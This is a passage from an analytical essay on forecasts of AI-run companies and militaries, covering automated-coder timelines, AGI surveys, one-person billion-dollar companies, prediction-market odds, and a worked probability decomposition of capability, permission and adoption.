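The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, by contrast, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas the old practice was for a person to initiate actions. The Pentagon made the revision in April 2026 without telling the public, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that the speed of war and rivals' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that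 a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. But the doctrine gives competition as the reason for the change.

Both pressures appeared in Delaware within a single year. In 2024 Judge Laster considered an agreement that gave the founder of Moelis, an investment bank, a veto over many of the board's decisions. Such agreements were common, but he ruled that market practice cannot override the statute that puts the board in charge. Within months, the legislature amended the law to allow such agreements. Delaware earns a large share of its revenue from companies that register there but could register elsewhere, so it faces the kind of competition between governments that LoPucki worries about.

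Even so, the rule that directors must be human could easily last for decades, because it costs companies little. A firm might pay its one director $300,000 a year. If its agents made 10,000 proposals a day and a person had to study each for five minutes, the firm would need about 104 reviewers, who would cost more than $10 million a year at $100,000 each. Companies therefore have much more to gain from weakening a rule that requires careful review than from abolishing one that requires only a human director. Lawmakers are likely to find it much easier to preserve humans' formal authority than their real authority, especially where rivals are outside the lawmakers' jurisdiction.

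## What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and far fewer concern the organisations that might use it. Companies and armies without people could arrive later than the AI abilities they would need. For example, if AI systems match the best loan officers in 2030, banks may still not let them approve loans that year. Legislators can also decide whether a company needs a human director, however capable AI becomes.

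### When AI might be able to do the work

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose main milestone is the "automated coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

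A company could pass this milestone and keep every engineer, because the definition depends on what the company would give up if it had to choose. The milestone also covers only one kind of work, at a few AI companies. Since August, the group has specified that its dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Pauses like OpenAI's in 2026 could delay the milestone even if the forecast is right under those assumptions.

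Kokotajlo's simplest method uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. He estimates that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The method therefore predicts an automated coder in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

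The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value for uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey, and starting from that value moves the date to autumn 2027. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. METR thinks its measurement is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

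The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. The model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered this to 60%, partly to allow for unforeseen problems.

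OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, which would need less human input to set its research questions, by March 2028. The company gives no probability of meeting this goal, and Sam Altman has said that it may miss it, according to the website The Gentle Light. OpenAI would presumably use the system in its own laboratory, so this target is closer than the others to a forecast about an organisation. But OpenAI could meet it while people still decided which results to pursue and which models to release.

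The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, reports much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires the AI to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation but doesn't require any employer to use it.

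Those medians also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The typical expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% if we take both figures at face value. It would reach 50% sometime after 2050.

Forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 could both be correct, because writing software is one occupation and the panel's definition of AGI covers hundreds. The forecasters disagree about how soon AGI would follow automated coders. The AI Futures Project expects automated coders to speed up the research that leads to AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone who expects that research to stay slow could accept Kokotajlo's date for coding and still expect AGI decades later.

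### The one-person billion-dollar company

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about an organisation. In May 2025 a reporter asked him when one person would first run a billion-dollar company, and he answered 2026, with 70% to 80% confidence. He had in mind a business "where you don't need a lot of human-institution-centric stuff to make money", according to SUCCESS's *The Neurological Edge* (2026). A year later he said the forecast was on track, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic CEO says first one-person £740 million AI company could emerge*.

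At the end of 2026, none of the companies that people usually cite clearly qualifies. In October, Exame's *Startups de uma pessoa só* (2026) reported that industry analyses found the idea right about the direction but not yet literally true.

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, has come closest to being a one-person billion-dollar company. According to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*, it had $401 million in sales in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026, with a staff of two, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother. Jurnalul's *Cum a ridicat un tip, fratele lui și 10 AI-uri, o companie* reports that Sam Altman told the New York Times he seemed to have won a betting pool he ran with other technology executives on when such a company would appear.

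But those are sales figures, and Amodei's forecast was about a company valued at a billion dollars. Medvi also has many more than two people working for it. Two engineers and seven account managers work for it on contract, and partner companies supply the doctors, prescriptions and shipping, according to CzechCrunch's *Když k miliardovým tržbám stačí dva lidi a umělá inteligence*. As the company grew, Gallagher replaced AI accounting tools with an accounting firm and online legal services with a law firm.

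Part of Medvi's success may not last either. Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* describes AI-generated photos of supposed patients and social-media ads by fake doctors. American drug regulators sent Medvi a warning letter about misleading claims on a website that used its name. Gallagher says an outside marketing agency ran the site.

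Other candidates are much smaller. Maor Shlomo built Base44, which lets people create software by describing it, and sold it for $80 million within months of its launch. He started alone but had a team of eight by the sale, according to SUCCESS. According to *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026), Ben Broca was Polsia's only employee when it reported annualised revenue of $4.5 million, although he relies on an outsourced "virtual team". Polsia sells an AI "co-founder" that supposedly runs a company by itself, so having a small staff also helps advertise its product.

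A true one-person company would still be weak evidence that AI systems make a company's decisions. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, long before modern AI agents. A sole founder may also keep more real authority than the head of a large firm. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Shlomo, a solo founder, had AI agents read customer feedback and suggest product ideas. He shut down his customer-support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the complaints himself, and he set an alarm every two or three hours at night to check that his servers were running.

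More people are starting companies alone. Sole founders started 36% of new companies on Carta, a platform that manages company shares, in 2025, up from 31% in 2024. In American industries where AI can do much of the work, business applications with no early sign of a payroll rose by 26.8% in two years, according to Under30CEO's *Solo Business Applications Climb as AI Fills the First Hire*. Yet existing small companies that adopted AI increased their headcount by about 7% more than similar companies that didn't. AI seems to help people start companies without staff, but it may also give owners reasons to hire once their companies are growing.

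### When AI might run companies

In November 2025, Altman said on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast that he would be ashamed if OpenAI weren't the first big company with an AI chief executive. He expected AI to run most of a large OpenAI division within a few years. But he added that people might take much longer to become comfortable with an AI in charge, even if it soon made most decisions well.

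Forecasters on the platform Metaculus expect a longer wait. There, will_aldred (2024) asked when a company above a given market value would first be openly run by an AI chief executive. *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025), also on Metaculus, covers one-person firms. Traders on the prediction market Manifold have bet on a "single-person unicorn", a one-person start-up worth at least $1 billion, and the site Accrue lists their odds.

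| Event | Forecast | People taking part | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company worth over $1 billion is openly run by an AI chief executive | August 2050 | 18 | November 2025 |
| The same for a company worth over $1 trillion | June 2065 | 18 | November 2025 |
| A one-employee company reaches $1 billion before 2030 (Metaculus) | 6% | 60 | November 2025 |
| A single-person unicorn exists before 2027 (Manifold) | 9% | 67 | June 2026 |
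| The same before 2029 | 27% | 23 | June 2026 |
| The same before 2031 | 42% | 25 | June 2026 |

These numbers deserve little weight. Only 18 people forecast when an AI chief executive would arrive. By June 2026, about 1,700 had forecast when "weakly general" AI would arrive, and the Metaculus median was June 2028. The odds for one-person companies also differ widely between platforms, at 27% on Manifold and 6% on Metaculus, even though Manifold's deadline is earlier. Medvi's publicity in April may explain some of the gap, since the Manifold odds are more recent.

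Definitions may explain more of it. Manifold's *What will be the first one-person company to reach a $1 billion* describes independent contractors as the biggest loophole and excludes companies that use them in place of employees. That rule would probably disqualify Medvi, which has seven account managers. In Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?*, a trader asked what would happen if AI did all the work and a company had fewer than one person. Fully automated firms, the subject of Patel's whole forecast, came up here only as a question about the wording.

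The word "openly" also limits what the Metaculus question measures. If a human chief executive approved every plan an AI system gave her, the company wouldn't count, even though the AI would hold nearly all the real authority. The 2050 forecast is about only the formal title, and companies could route their decisions through AI long before then.

A published scenario, written as a history from the year 2041, describes one way this automation could happen. Its author says explicitly that it is not a prediction. In the scenario, workers in the 2020s consult AI more and more, and managers then reorganize work so that software can handle it well. In the early to mid-2030s, AI systems start advising on what to automate next. People at first watch the automated processes closely, but later make only the high-level choices about how those processes fit together.

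The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. They aren't very successful, and their human boards do much of what managers used to do. Automated management still spreads quickly over the next few years, and many companies end up with a human board and some human workers but almost no human managers. Cheap general-purpose robots don't replace many of the remaining workers until the late 2030s. By 2041 nearly every country still requires human directors, but the directors increasingly let AI do their work.

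The scenario is useful mainly for its order of events, in which middle managers disappear before manual workers and decisions pass to AI before the law changes. Patel also expects managers to go, but he imagines copies of one brilliant executive, whereas companies in this scenario automate one procedure after another and use little that resembles an artificial person. In both accounts, companies that are slow to adopt AI lose to competitors with lower prices. The dates are the least reliable part of the scenario because the author chose them to make a coherent story.

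The bank Saxo publishes a yearly list of deliberately outrageous predictions. In one of them, *A Fortune 500 company names an AI model as CEO*, rivals copy the company after two good quarters. The scenario is a thought experiment for investors and shouldn't count as a forecast.

All of these forecasts are about companies. The Pentagon's target date for its Autonomous Warfare Command isn't a forecast of a fully automated military, because people would run that headquarters.

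### From ability to organisations: an illustration

Suppose two readers want to estimate the chance that by 2040 at least 1% of large companies will have no human workers or managers, only owners and a board. Each can split the estimate into the chance that AI systems can do all the work and management (capability), the chance that regulators, insurers and investors allow it (permission), and the chance that enough companies then choose it (adoption). The numbers below are invented.

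| | Confident reader | Sceptical reader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Permission, if AI is capable | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Adoption, if AI is capable and permitted | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| All three | 27% | 3% | 9 |

Disagreement about permission contributes most to the ninefold gap between the two readers' estimates. Disagreement about capability contributes least, even though most published forecasts are about capability. If both readers became certain that AI would be capable, the confident reader's estimate would rise only to 30% and the other's to 6%, which is still a fivefold gap.

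Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the sceptic sees a 20% chance that regulators and investors would give permission if AI were capable, but only a 2% chance if it weren't. Her overall estimate for permission is then 11%. Multiplying by 11% instead of 20% would count her doubts about capability twice and give about 1.7% instead of 3%. The same goes for adoption, since few companies would adopt something that didn't work or that their insurer refused to cover.

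The sceptic could still see a higher chance that most large companies will route their important decisions through AI by 2040. Companies mostly don't need anyone's permission to ask an AI system for a plan, and they don't have to dismiss anyone to do it. If she keeps capability at 0.5 but raises permission to 0.9 and adoption to 0.6, she gets 27%, the same as the confident reader's figure for companies without people. Even 27% may be too low, because an AI system can shape a decision without being able to run the whole company.

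A single probability that armed forces will be permitted to let AI make decisions would hide large differences between uses. The same person might reasonably put it at 0.9 for missile defence and close to zero for launching nuclear weapons. A government can also give itself permission, and may do so suddenly in a war, so a low peacetime estimate could quickly become out of date.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

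In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research. The AI Futures Project now estimates that progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

The group considers its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. Its section on mid-2026 was less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario, leading American companies had weaker security than the scenario described, and one survey showed no increase in public attention to AI. The technical predictions have so far been more accurate than those about governments and the public, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of organisations. However, the group graded its own work and chose which measures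 to include.

The title also suggests more certainty than its writers had. Lifland explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, was 2030, while the group's model at the time gave December 2028. He had added time for unknown problems and now thinks he was right to. The group later pushed its dates for autonomous coding to around the early 2030s, then moved them earlier again in 2026. Medians can move by 18 months in one quarter, so any single date is very rough.

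Amodei's forecast looks worse. He gave a 25% chance that the year would end without a one-person billion-dollar company, while Manifold's June odds implied 91%. If no such company appears by then, the result will favour the traders' forecast over his by a factor of about 3.6. The traders had an extra year of evidence, but Amodei had the same evidence when he said in May that his forecast was on track.

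Forecasts of slow change are harder to grade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, and events in 2026 can't prove that wrong. The evidence so far is mixed on their claim that organisations take very long to restructure. Code review at one software company changed rapidly, but the share of McKinsey's respondents who see any effect on earnings has not risen. Forecasters who give early dates face more tests, so a longer list of failures doesn't by itself make them worse forecasters.

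The Metaculus forecast for an AI chief executive has moved earlier. In October 2024, Metaculus showed a date of January 2082. Two months later the date was July 2057, with half of the probability between 2034 and 2091. By November 2025, the forecast for a billion-dollar company was 2050. The older dates may be for the trillion-dollar version of the question, so the real shift could be much smaller. There are also so few forecasters that a couple of new participants could have caused the shift.

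Many people who predict rapid change would profit if others believed them. Amodei said his forecast was on track at a conference for developers who build on Anthropic's models, and by October he was steering the company towards a possible $2 trillion stock-market listing, Fortune reported. James Currier, a venture capitalist, also has a stake. He told Fortune (2024) that he didn't know many people who doubted that a one-person unicorn, a start-up worth at least $1 billion, would come. The Founder Institute, which trains start-up founders, claims that one already exists, based on a billion-dollar purchase of a product that one person had largely built. Mint's *What one needs to build a tech unicorn* suggests that the shrinking staffs of highly valued start-ups may owe as much to investors' enthusiasm as to productivity.

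Sceptics and independent forecasters usually have less money at stake, but they have reputations to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor publish under the name of their thesis, "AI as Normal Technology", and Kokotajlo's group is best known for its scenario "AI 2027". Statements that go against a speaker's interest therefore deserve more attention. Altman sells AI to companies, so his admission that people may be slow to accept an AI chief executive is better evidence than his enthusiasm for the idea.
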